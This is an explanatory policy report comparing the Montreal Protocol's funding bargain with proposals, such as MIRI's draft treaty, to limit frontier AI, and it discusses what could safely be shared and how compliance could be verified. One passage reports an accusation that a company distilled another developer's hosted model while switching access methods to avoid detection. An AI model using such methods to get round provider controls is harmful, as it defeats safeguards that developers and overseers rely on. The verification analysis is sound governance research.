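The budget for 2024 to 2026 was the largest ever, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. It grew partly because an amendment that members adopted in Kigali in 2016 also requires them to cut back hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm ozone, but they strongly warm the climate.

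Members agreed a $695 million budget for 2027–29 in Kigali on 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that only $360 million of this is new money and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need.

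The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it did not match real needs. The large amount left over suggests that countries have been slow to spend the money they already had, so the lower budget may not delay projects right away. But developing countries have accepted permanent limits, while donors decide every three years how much to pay.

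### Who controls the money

China and India had reason to fear that donors would run the Fund as they pleased, so its rules give developing and industrial countries equal power. An Executive Committee of 14 members, seven from each group, approves every project. The chair alternates between the groups. The committee tries to decide by consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so when all 14 members vote, four members of either group can block a project.

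At the London meeting, members also adopted a double majority for changes to the phase-out schedule. Such a change needs two-thirds of all members, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. It binds every member after six months, even those that voted against it. The rule let members bring deadlines forward quickly as replacements improved, and it prevented the donors alone from forcing stricter deadlines on developing countries.

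Neither rule makes donors pay, so developing countries also obtained a clause linking their obligations to the money. Article 5 states that their capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial help and technology transfer. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The members then decide what to do, and until they do, they cannot start the usual non-compliance procedure against it.

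The clause does not automatically release a country from its limits, and it does not settle what happens to a donor that does not pay. Duval, in a note for the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*, treated whether failing to contribute even counts as a breach as an open question. The clause probably mattered most in bargaining, because donors knew that cutting funding too far would give developing countries a recognised excuse for delay. In 1999, for example, Malaysia said it would have to postpone its CFC phase-out until more money was available.

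### Payments, trade or cheap substitutes?

DeSombre, drawing on earlier work with Joanne Kauffman (1996), considers the Fund the essential element in bringing developing countries in. The timing supports this, since the 1987 text already included the later deadlines and the trade rules, yet few developing countries joined until members agreed to pay. China and India had named money as their condition and joined soon after they got it.

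The timing is not conclusive, however, because the trade rules took effect in stages between 1990 and 1993, as the Fund was starting. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India had planned to expand its CFC production. It changed course in 1992, when its market was shrinking and it had also been promised payment.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules helped bring countries in. Its production of the chemicals was growing fast enough that it could probably have become self-sufficient, and early estimates put its cost of switching well above what the Fund was likely to offer. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European customers. It joined in 1992. The OECD notes that South Korea had other reasons to join, including public concern about the ozone layer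 and signals from large chemical companies that CFCs had no future.

Barrett regards the trade restrictions as the treaty's main incentive and writes that members never had to impose them, because the threat was enough. That fits the ban on products such as refrigerators, since China, India and South Korea had joined before it was due to start, but it fits less well with the ban on importing CFCs, which took effect in 1990, before any of the three joined.

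In an earlier article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argued that the payments changed what the treaty had to enforce. Once poor countries were willing to join in exchange for money, the hard part was making rich countries pay. Carraro and Siniscalco found the same commitment problem in theory, and the size of the latest budget suggests that it remains.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs only partly explain why countries joined, because few existed when countries signed the treaty. The chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for them in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. An industry group concluded that year that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Many early substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Companies invested in them because the treaty guaranteed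 customers, and some industries then found methods that cost less than the old ones. Texas Instruments, for instance, redesigned its electronics production and saved more than $300,000 a year on cleaning.

China and India still needed payment because substitutes were not cheap enough on their own, but falling prices kept the bill small enough for donors to accept. Some opponents also became supporters, since the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements, and the Fund spent much of its money on equipment and expertise from industrial countries.

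The OECD considers it impossible to fully separate these influences, but its account of how they combined is convincing. Money brought China and India into the treaty. Both could have supplied the chemicals to countries outside it, so once they joined, almost every other country had more to lose by staying out. The Fund mattered most for countries that could make the chemicals themselves, while the trade rules mattered most for those that depended on imports or exports.

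### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

When DeSombre wrote in 2000, it was uncertain whether developing countries would stop using CFCs once their extra time ran out. By the 2010 deadline, they had almost entirely stopped. Members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The most serious known breach came afterwards. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, when they should have been falling. Rigby and colleagues (2019), cited by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, traced much of the increase to China. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise,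 and most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China then increased inspections and prosecuted some offenders. Park and colleagues found in 2021 that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, slightly below their level before the rise. Global emissions also fell sharply.

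The Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production. That money closed known factories, but it could not stop others from starting small illegal ones while the chemical was still useful and cheap to make. The evidence does not show that the Chinese government planned the breach, so a treaty can fail in this way even when a signatory government wants to comply.

Scientists could locate the source only because stations were downwind. Much of the world still has too few stations. The Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announced pilot projects to improve monitoring, but at the Kigali meeting in November, members could not agree on arrangements for new stations. EcoPortal reports that some potential host countries were concerned about legal liability and control of their data. Members also discussed an unexplained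 gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the larger amounts that scientists observe in the atmosphere.

### What an AI bargain could borrow

The order in which countries joined the Montreal Protocol is a useful guide for an AI treaty. If the two powers first won over the near-frontier countries that could supply others with advanced AI, the threat of excluding the remaining countries would be stronger. The extra $80 million for China and India also shows that a bargain can set aside money for particular countries without promising the same amount to all the others.

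Later deadlines for some countries would work badly in an AI treaty. Ozone damage depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so ten more years of modest use by developing countries did limited harm. A near-frontier country with ten more years to train models could build what the limits were meant to prevent. A user country could safely have the extra time but would gain little from it.

Violations of an AI treaty would also be harder to detect. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so foreign scientists can measure it without permission. Outsiders may be able to see a large data centre, but they usually cannot tell what its chips are computing, so an AI treaty would depend much more on inspectors whom the host government lets in.

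The Protocol's payment formula is the hardest part to copy. A refrigerator factory that stopped using CFCs still made refrigerators, so an accountant could compare its costs before and after. Some costs of an AI limit could be calculated in a similar way. A government that had to leave 10,000 Nvidia H100s idle, at the 2025 price of roughly $30,000 each, could claim about $300 million for the hardware, less whatever it could earn by renting the chips out for permitted work. But the larger loss would be the medicines, companies or military advantages that a more advanced model might have produced. Nobody can price these in advance, and a government that expects them to be enormous could reject any payment based on the cost of its chips.

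## What have people proposed to offer in exchange for limits on frontier AI?

Proposals for bargains over AI offer countries access to AI or computing power, usually without specifying how much. Most don't estimate the value of what a country would give up. The proposals differ in what restraint they ask for, who would decide, and what would happen to countries that stayed out.

### Coalitions led by one bloc

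In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, sketched a bargain that a coalition of democracies could offer. The coalition would secure the supply of AI chips, advance quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this exchange to Atoms for Peace. He hoped that even the adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same terms.

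A third country could accept this offer without limiting its own AI. Amodei asked supporters for political backing, and asked only the coalition's adversaries to stop competing. The coalition would still race. Scher and colleagues list the essay among plans to move ahead while slowing opponents.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI policy, came closer to a benefit-sharing bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies, which control most of the chip supply chain, would limit their own frontier AI development too, through safety regulation rather than a cap on training. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and act together to stop non-members from undercutting them.

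Both plans put the United States and its allies on one side, so a third country could seek a better offer from the other, much as India turned to France for reactor fuel when American supplies stopped. If Washington and Beijing made rival offers, each would improve what a country could get by refusing the other, a problem that a joint offer would avoid.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models in a public-private partnership. Other countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. People in participating countries could connect to the partnership's model directly, or the partnership could transfer it to a licensed organisation in their country, which would run it for local users. The agency would monitor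 licensed organisations to stop them from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous purposes, much as nuclear inspectors check that nobody diverts reactor fuel.

Belfield also considers countries outside the partnership. One argument for including them is the moral one that everyone should benefit from such a powerful technology. He also mentions the biodiversity treaties, which give poorer countries a share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources. That precedent fits AI poorly because the poorer countries had something that foreign companies wanted, whereas a country with few chips and no AI programme has little AI development that it could offer to limit.

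### Institutions open to many countries

The earlier proposals, from 2023, were for institutions that most countries could join. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it. They thought it might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only states that had joined a system of AI rules. Without such a condition, the Collaborative would be a form of aid, with no limits on AI required in return.

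Ho and colleagues also questioned how much access alone would achieve. A country may lack the infrastructure, education and local companies needed to use an advanced model, and supplying these would probably be expensive. The benefit of joining (*B* in the participation condition) could therefore be small even if the givers fully kept their promise.

Later that year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter arrangement, in which a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other such development and share the benefits of the joint project equitably.

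*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a scheme based on trade. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if their AI rules met minimum standards. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, or to sell chips to those countries. A country that joined would receive no new technology, but it would keep its export markets, which was also part of what South Korea gained by joining the Montreal Protocol.

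| Proposal | What it offers | Restraint it requires | Who decides | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition (2024) | A share of AI's benefits | Political support; adversaries stop competing | The democracies in the coalition | Adversaries lose access to chips and face a stronger military |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | Benefits of safe frontier AI | Regulation of frontier AI at home | The United States and its allies | Members act to stop them undercutting the rules |
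| Allied partnership (2025) | Use of a jointly built model | Certified regulation of frontier AI | The partnership, with an international agency as monitor | No advanced chips without certification |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | Access to advanced AI | Possibly, joining a system of AI rules | The partnership | No access through the partnership |
| MAGIC (2023) | A share of the benefits of the only advanced AI project | No other advanced AI development | Member states | The ban is meant to be global |
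| Certification (2023) | Continued trade with certified countries | AI rules that meet minimum standards | An international organisation | Possible loss of export markets and chip supplies |

None of these institutions exists, but later proposals reused parts of them. Belfield's import rule applies Trager's idea to chips, the good that a near-frontier country most needs to buy. Scher and colleagues moved the single global project from the start of an agreement to its end, listing a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their limits.

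Miotti later wrote a draft treaty with Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Article VII, on sharing benefits, is a single sentence in which each member would undertake "to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The wording resembles the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the nuclear powers have interpreted very loosely. Like that treaty's article on peaceful nuclear energy, Article VII specifies no amount, supplier or date, so a government that gave up a serious AI programme in return could not easily show later that anyone had broken the promise.

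### What members would give up under the two-power draft

The most complete proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China is from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require each member to find every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips within 120 days and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would continuously monitor their use.

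Members could freely train models below a lower threshold of 10²² operations, which 16 H100s would reach in about a week by Scher and colleagues' estimate. For anything larger, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. A university in Kenya that wanted to train a Swahili model for a month on 16 H100s would therefore need permission from both the United States and China.

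The draft would let the central technical body make exceptions and authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and its article on research encourages work on drug discovery and climate modelling. These exceptions lower the cost of restraint (*C*), because a country might still obtain some of the medicines it would otherwise fear losing. But the country could not count on them, since the two powers could veto each one.

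Those powers would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would set policy, and each would have a veto. Amendments would need only the council's agreement and would then apply to everyone. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. In return for this control, the United States and China would fund the central budget.

### How much access the draft promises

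In the strategy discussion before their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team goes further in a separate commentary on countries that stay out, suggesting that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes and that wealthier members would help lower-income ones with expertise and costs. The articles that governments would sign include very little of this.

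| What a member might want | In the articles | In the notes and commentary |
|---|---|---|
| To keep its large chip clusters | Yes, under monitoring | Presented as a reason to join |
| To buy more AI chips | Normally approved between members | Presented as a reason to join |
| To buy chipmaking equipment | Only if the United States and China both agree | Caution explained by the risk that a buyer might later withdraw |
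| To use other members' computing clusters | No promise | Yes, for socially beneficial uses |
| To use other members' models | No promise; the article on testing leaves access to the model's owner | Access to AI technology as an inducement |
| Technical assistance | No promise | Yes, for lower-income countries |
| Help with costs | The two powers fund the central budget; nothing on national costs | Cost-sharing by wealthier members |

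The articles mainly offer a country permission to keep owning and buying AI chips. If it can already do so, joining leaves it no better off than it is now. The pressure to join comes from the draft's presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any non-member. In the participation condition, *B* is close to zero, and the draft gives countries a reason to join by lowering the outside option, *O*.

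Nuclear suppliers did much the same when they began making exports conditional on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helped bring in Italy, Japan and South Korea. A similar condition on chip exports could work on a near-frontier country that imports its chips. Chips wear out and become obsolete, as the MIRI team points out, so an outsider's stock would become less useful each year. This would counteract the growth in computing power that, in Gan's model, makes a follower more dangerous during a long pause.

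The threat is much weaker for a country that mainly uses AI. Under the draft, a non-member could not buy chips but could still rent them inside member countries, where inspectors would check that it was not training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could ban such rentals and even bar outsiders from hosted models, but their draft does neither. A government whose hospitals and companies rent all their AI from abroad would lose little by either staying out or joining. Even a modest promise of cheaper computing, which the articles do not contain, might therefore persuade it to join.

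Countries that supply the chip industry could lose business under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues at MIRI name Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members, because Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. ASML would need both Washington and Beijing to agree to any sale of equipment intended for AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The articles provide no compensation for the lost business, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the council could admit states with particular leverage over AI development, so a supplier might gain influence in return. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, they propose a special arrangement like its present agreement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging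 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same cap on training but different institutions, and it gives third countries more power. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction.

| | MIRI's November 2025 draft | The book's draft |
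|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The United States and China at first | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Role of other members | Recommend changes, attend reviews | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and the budget |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time |
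| Who pays the regular budget | Council members | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's |
| Help with beneficial uses of AI | None in the articles | Voluntary contributions |

Under the book's draft, more countries would therefore pay, but they would have a say in how the agency spends the money. Of the two drafts, only the book's has articles that mention helping members use safe AI, and each donor would decide whether to give anything.

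Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might build up to their agreement in stages. In the second stage, countries would pool resources so that they could benefit from AI without each running a fully independent programme. The cap on training and the inspections would come later. Third countries would probably like this order, since they would get some access before giving anything up. The two powers might like it less, because a country could take the access and then decline to sign. They present the stages as one possible path, without recommending it.

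### Proposals that begin with fairness

Researchers who start from the needs of poorer countries have given more thought to the benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a University of Oxford paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its framework has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The paper also sets out what a country would need before it could make good use of such help, which addresses the doubt Ho and colleagues raised two years earlier.

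Adan and colleagues' framework and MIRI's draft would partly complement each other. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, specifies the limits down to the number of chips but leaves the benefits vague, while the framework concentrates on ways to deliver benefits. But Adan and colleagues designed it for what they call Global Majority countries, meaning most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and few of those countries could train a frontier model soon. A negotiator would need to offer something else to win over France or Canada.

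*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, recommends "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms, data and applications so that developing countries can catch up faster. Its model for this is the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Its model for decision-making is the UN climate convention, in which countries participate equally but richer ones accept heavier duties.

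MIRI's draft agreement would forbid members to share prohibited research by publishing it, teaching it or funding it abroad. This ban would cover many of the algorithms that help a country catch up in AI. Sharing applications would conflict with the ban far less, because a country can use a diagnostic tool without learning how to train the model behind it.

### How long the limits would last

MIRI's agreement would have no end date, which matters to a government deciding whether to stop its AI programme. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might need to last decades, and suggest lifting it only after researchers have built a long record of solving the problem of keeping AI aligned with human interests. The draft's amendment rule would allow only the United States and China, acting together, to relax the limits.

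In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke recommends a much shorter commitment. He assumes that NATO members and China sign an agreement capping the computing power used for training, while some states with less but still significant capability stay out.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
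| How the limits end | The United States and China agree | Signatories agree on conditions that a new organisation proposes, or let the agreement end |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duty on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None specified |

Finke offers third countries no access or money, but his end date could make a bargain cheaper. Suppose that restraint costs a country 1 unit a year, and that the country values each year's cost at 95 per cent of the previous year's. A permanent limit then costs it 20 units in today's terms, a five-year limit about 4.5 and a seven-year limit about 6. If the two powers paid once, at signing, they could offer less than a quarter as much for a five-year limit as for a permanent one.

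The saving is smaller if the access arrives year by year, because the access would presumably stop when the limit did. The powers would still have to offer the country about 1 unit each year. A shorter term still reduces what the country stands to lose if the access never comes, but it would help less if the country's researchers had emigrated or changed careers by the time the limit ended.

Leaving the treaty could be expensive under MIRI's draft. A member that had joined with 10,000 H100s, worth about $300 million at 2025 prices, would have to send them to a place the Executive Council had approved or make them permanently unusable, and the article mentions no compensation. A country that never joined would be unable to buy new chips and might face action against its programme, but it could keep its existing chips until then. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, since a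 member could otherwise build up chips and then leave, but it also gives a cautious government a reason not to join.

Finke bases his four months' notice for withdrawal on a scenario in which a third country that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned data centre on that scale would take 12 months, and the fastest that anyone has completed took about four. To stay ahead, the signatories therefore need to be able to leave within four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. By this reasoning, a bargain that brought in every near-frontier country would also make it safer for the two powers to bind themselves more tightly.

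Finke acknowledges that with a fixed end date, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to resume as fast as possible. Any computing power a third country had received as its benefit could become part of those preparations.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies held back. *Policy on the AI Exponential* later compared AI and politics to two creatures living at very different speeds. By September, Amodei had concluded that the technology itself must slow. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that developers should improve their models more gradually so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though progress would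 "still seem fast".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the essay as a three-part plan for regulating the industry and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that competition between companies makes the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A third country could ask a similar question about limits designed by the two countries with the most advanced AI.

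Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", where much depends on how carefully each one works.

National laws and company decisions do not bind laboratories in other countries. A slowdown by the leaders alone places no limits on a third country and helps it catch up, although a complete halt would let it catch up sooner. For example, a country might have a hundredth of the leaders' effective computing power, with chips and algorithms that together improve sixfold a year. If the leaders also improve sixfold a year, it never catches up. If they slow to threefold, the gap halves each year and the country catches up in about 6.6 years, compared with 2.6 if they stop. These rates are illustrative,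 and the country would progress more slowly if it had been borrowing many of its ideas from the leaders.

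## Can advanced AI be shared without helping recipients break the limits?

A country that received AI or computing power under a bargain could use some of it to build models it had promised not to. The risk depends on what the two powers share. A hospital program that reads chest X-rays would not help a government build a frontier model, but a thousand advanced chips could produce a prohibited model in under a month.

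### From finished applications to training methods

The table ranks seven possible benefits from least to most useful to a recipient trying to break the limits. Nobody has measured these risks directly, so the order is a judgement based largely on the advantages and risks that Dennis and colleagues list.

| Benefit | Help towards a prohibited model | Can the giver take it back? | Independence it gives |
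|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | Almost none | Yes, if the giver hosts them | Very little |
| Money | Little, while chip sales are controlled | Future payments only | A lot, except over AI |
| Structured access to a general model | Some | Yes | Little |
| Supervised computing in a foreign data centre | Some, depending on the supervision | Yes, at once | Moderate |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | A lot | Hardly, though they age | A lot |
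| Model weights (trained parameters) | A lot, if the model is unreleased | No | A lot |
| Training methods | A lot, for a country with chips | No | Most |

Money is one of the less risky benefits to share only while the two powers control who can buy chips. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. Without those controls, a recipient government could spend its payments on hardware, and giving it money would be as risky as giving it chips.

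Structured access is safer than handing over a model, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests and limit how far users modify the system. But users still see the model's answers, and a developer can use them to train a cheaper model, which is called distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He also accused it of using banned chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

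Under a pact, distillation would mainly help a recipient approach what the hosted model could already do. A recipient might get further by using the model to research better training methods. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much this way. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement is weak support for sharing today's best ones. Scher and colleagues also expect that checking what an existing model is being used for will be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

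With supervised computing, the recipient rents chips in a data centre that someone else runs. The provider can increase, reduce or end the service, and can classify customers' jobs to check that none is a large training run. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two versions. One gives customers direct use of the hardware, which suits skilled developers who want to build their own systems. The other provides ready-made tools for building applications, which gives customers less freedom and probably makes misuse easier to spot.

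A country that receives a model's weights can continue training from where the original developer stopped. MIRI's draft agreement therefore sets a lower cap, 10²³ operations, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. Giving a country one of the downloadable models adds no risk, because it could already get a copy. Sharing the weights of an unreleased frontier model would give the country a model it was forbidden to build.

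Training methods come last because they make every chip a country owns more useful. If a method cuts the computation needed to train a given model by two-thirds, 16 chips can do the work of 48. Dennis and colleagues point out that such knowledge is of little use without chips, data and skilled staff. Sharing it is therefore most dangerous with near-frontier countries, which have all three.

### Safety against independence

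The benefits that are safest to share also tend to leave the recipient most dependent on the supplier. Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system that answers patients' questions in a local language. If it uses a foreign company's hosted model, that company can monitor the ministry's use, refuse some requests or switch the service off. If it has the model's weights and its own chips, the ministry can retrain the model, keep patients' records at home and keep the service running after a dispute with the supplier. But the two powers would find it harder to tell whether anyone was retraining the model for another purpose.

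Dennis and colleagues see a fundamental tension in sharing AI under outside controls, because the controls undermine the self-determination that sharing is supposed to promote. India's government, for example, has made open-source models a core part of its plan for locally developed AI applications. A hosted service could perform the same tasks but would give Indian developers less control.

Giving money partly avoids the conflict between sharing benefits and enforcing the limits. A government can spend it on roads, schools or foreign AI services without asking the giver, and the main thing it cannot buy is unmonitored computing power. Money therefore appeals to countries that want general development, but it does little for those that want their own AI industry.

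One option between a hosted service and an outright gift is to put chips in the recipient's country but connect them with slow cables. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so with 2025 methods such a cluster could run models but could not practically train a large one. The ministry could then keep its records in the country. Someone would still have to check that nobody replaced the cables, and new training methods that needed less communication between chips would weaken the safeguard.

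Another option is to build controls into the chips. MIRI's draft would allow mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable them remotely if it could not verify their use. Chips on a country's own soil would then be nearly as easy to withdraw as a rented service, and would give the country little more independence than renting. Dennis and colleagues caution that such hardware still needs substantial research into whether it would work and its drawbacks.

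### How many chips would be a safe gift?

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that MIRI's draft uses as its standard. Real training runs keep chips busy only part of the time, so assume 50 per cent use. The time that *n* chips need to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations is then

*days* = 10²⁴ ÷ (*n* × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Sixteen chips, the draft's unmonitored maximum, need about four years, and a thousand need about 23 days. Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips, because they assume an 8-bit format in which an H100 works about twice as fast.

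A gift of 16 chips becomes riskier over time because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given model. A secret project that would take four years now could take less time later. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold a year, but progress is sometimes faster. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself. The table shows how long a cluster would take to match a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today.

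| H100s | With today's algorithms | After two years of threefold gains | After two years of sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 162 days | 41 days |
| 100 | 234 days | 26 days | 6.5 days |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 2.6 days | 16 hours |

If gains were threefold each year, the powers would have to cut the gift from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years to keep the four-year delay. If gains were sixfold each year, even one chip would be too many by then.

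The recipient might not break the cap. After two years of sixfold annual gains, training the same model would take about 2.8 × 10²² operations, under 3 per cent of the limit. The recipient would still need approval, which the draft requires for runs above 10²² operations. But after about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, or 4.2 at threefold, the run would fall below that threshold, and the recipient could legally train the model without telling anyone.

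Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body could respond to this problem by lowering the thresholds and the permitted cluster size, perhaps to eight H100s, subject to the two powers' vetoes. A country that had accepted 16 chips in good faith might then have to place them under monitoring. The draft's restrictions on research would also slow algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, then after two years 16 chips would still need about 650 days. A gift of chips is therefore much safer under a treaty that limits research than under one that limits only training runs.

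These times account only for hardware. A recipient would also need data and skilled engineers, and a first attempt could fail. The chips would age, so the gift would lose value unless the giver replaced them. But small gifts can add up. If 63 universities in one country each received 16 H100s, the country would have 1,008. The draft forbids owners from combining such clusters or linking them to evade the limit, but inspectors would have to detect violations.

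### What inspectors can and cannot establish

Inspectors can find the largest data centres most easily. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 100,000 H100s to be hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand. Intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A secret site with 1,000 chips could therefore escape notice and still reach the cap in 23 days.

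Chips are easier to track when their starting location is known. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as an established way to confirm where exported chips are, and video inspection as relatively established. It also describes a newer method that requires no visit: a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than about 150 kilometres away. This test could show that a donated chip was still near Nairobi, but not what it was computing.

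Checking what chips are doing is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Large clusters work so quickly that the owner of a 1,000-chip site could complete a prohibited run between monthly inspections. Yearly visits might be enough for 16 chips today, but not after two years of rapid algorithmic progress.

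Continuous monitoring could close that gap. Inspectors could stay on site, or cameras and power meters could record activity between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops another approach, in which equipment at the edge of a data centre makes short, time-stamped digital fingerprints of all the traffic that enters or leaves. The operator must later show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. If they do, the inspector can be satisfied that the centre ran nothing undeclared. The paper describes verifying AI agreements as a new field of research, so a treaty signed now could not rely on a long record of such systems in use.

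Chips that report reliably on themselves are further off. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that mechanisms that could withstand a capable government would take two to five more years to develop, plus time to install. Until then, they conclude, inspectors would need continuous access to the site, or the owner would have to switch the chips off. The most demanding level of assurance in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The paper cites a judgement that this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

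Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would reveal nothing about undeclared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that a country could develop better algorithms in a small secret data centre and use them there. Checks on declared chips would still stop it from using those algorithms in its largest data centres, which inspectors would probably know about. This protection is valuable as long as a dangerous model needs a large data centre, but it weakens as algorithms improve.

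Supervised computing avoids several of these difficulties. The chips stay in a place the two powers already monitor, so nobody has to search a foreign country for them, and the provider can stop a suspicious job. With current technology, it is probably the most the powers could safely offer a country that wants to train its own models.

### Chips in one country, customers in another

Customers in one country can use chips located in another. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026).

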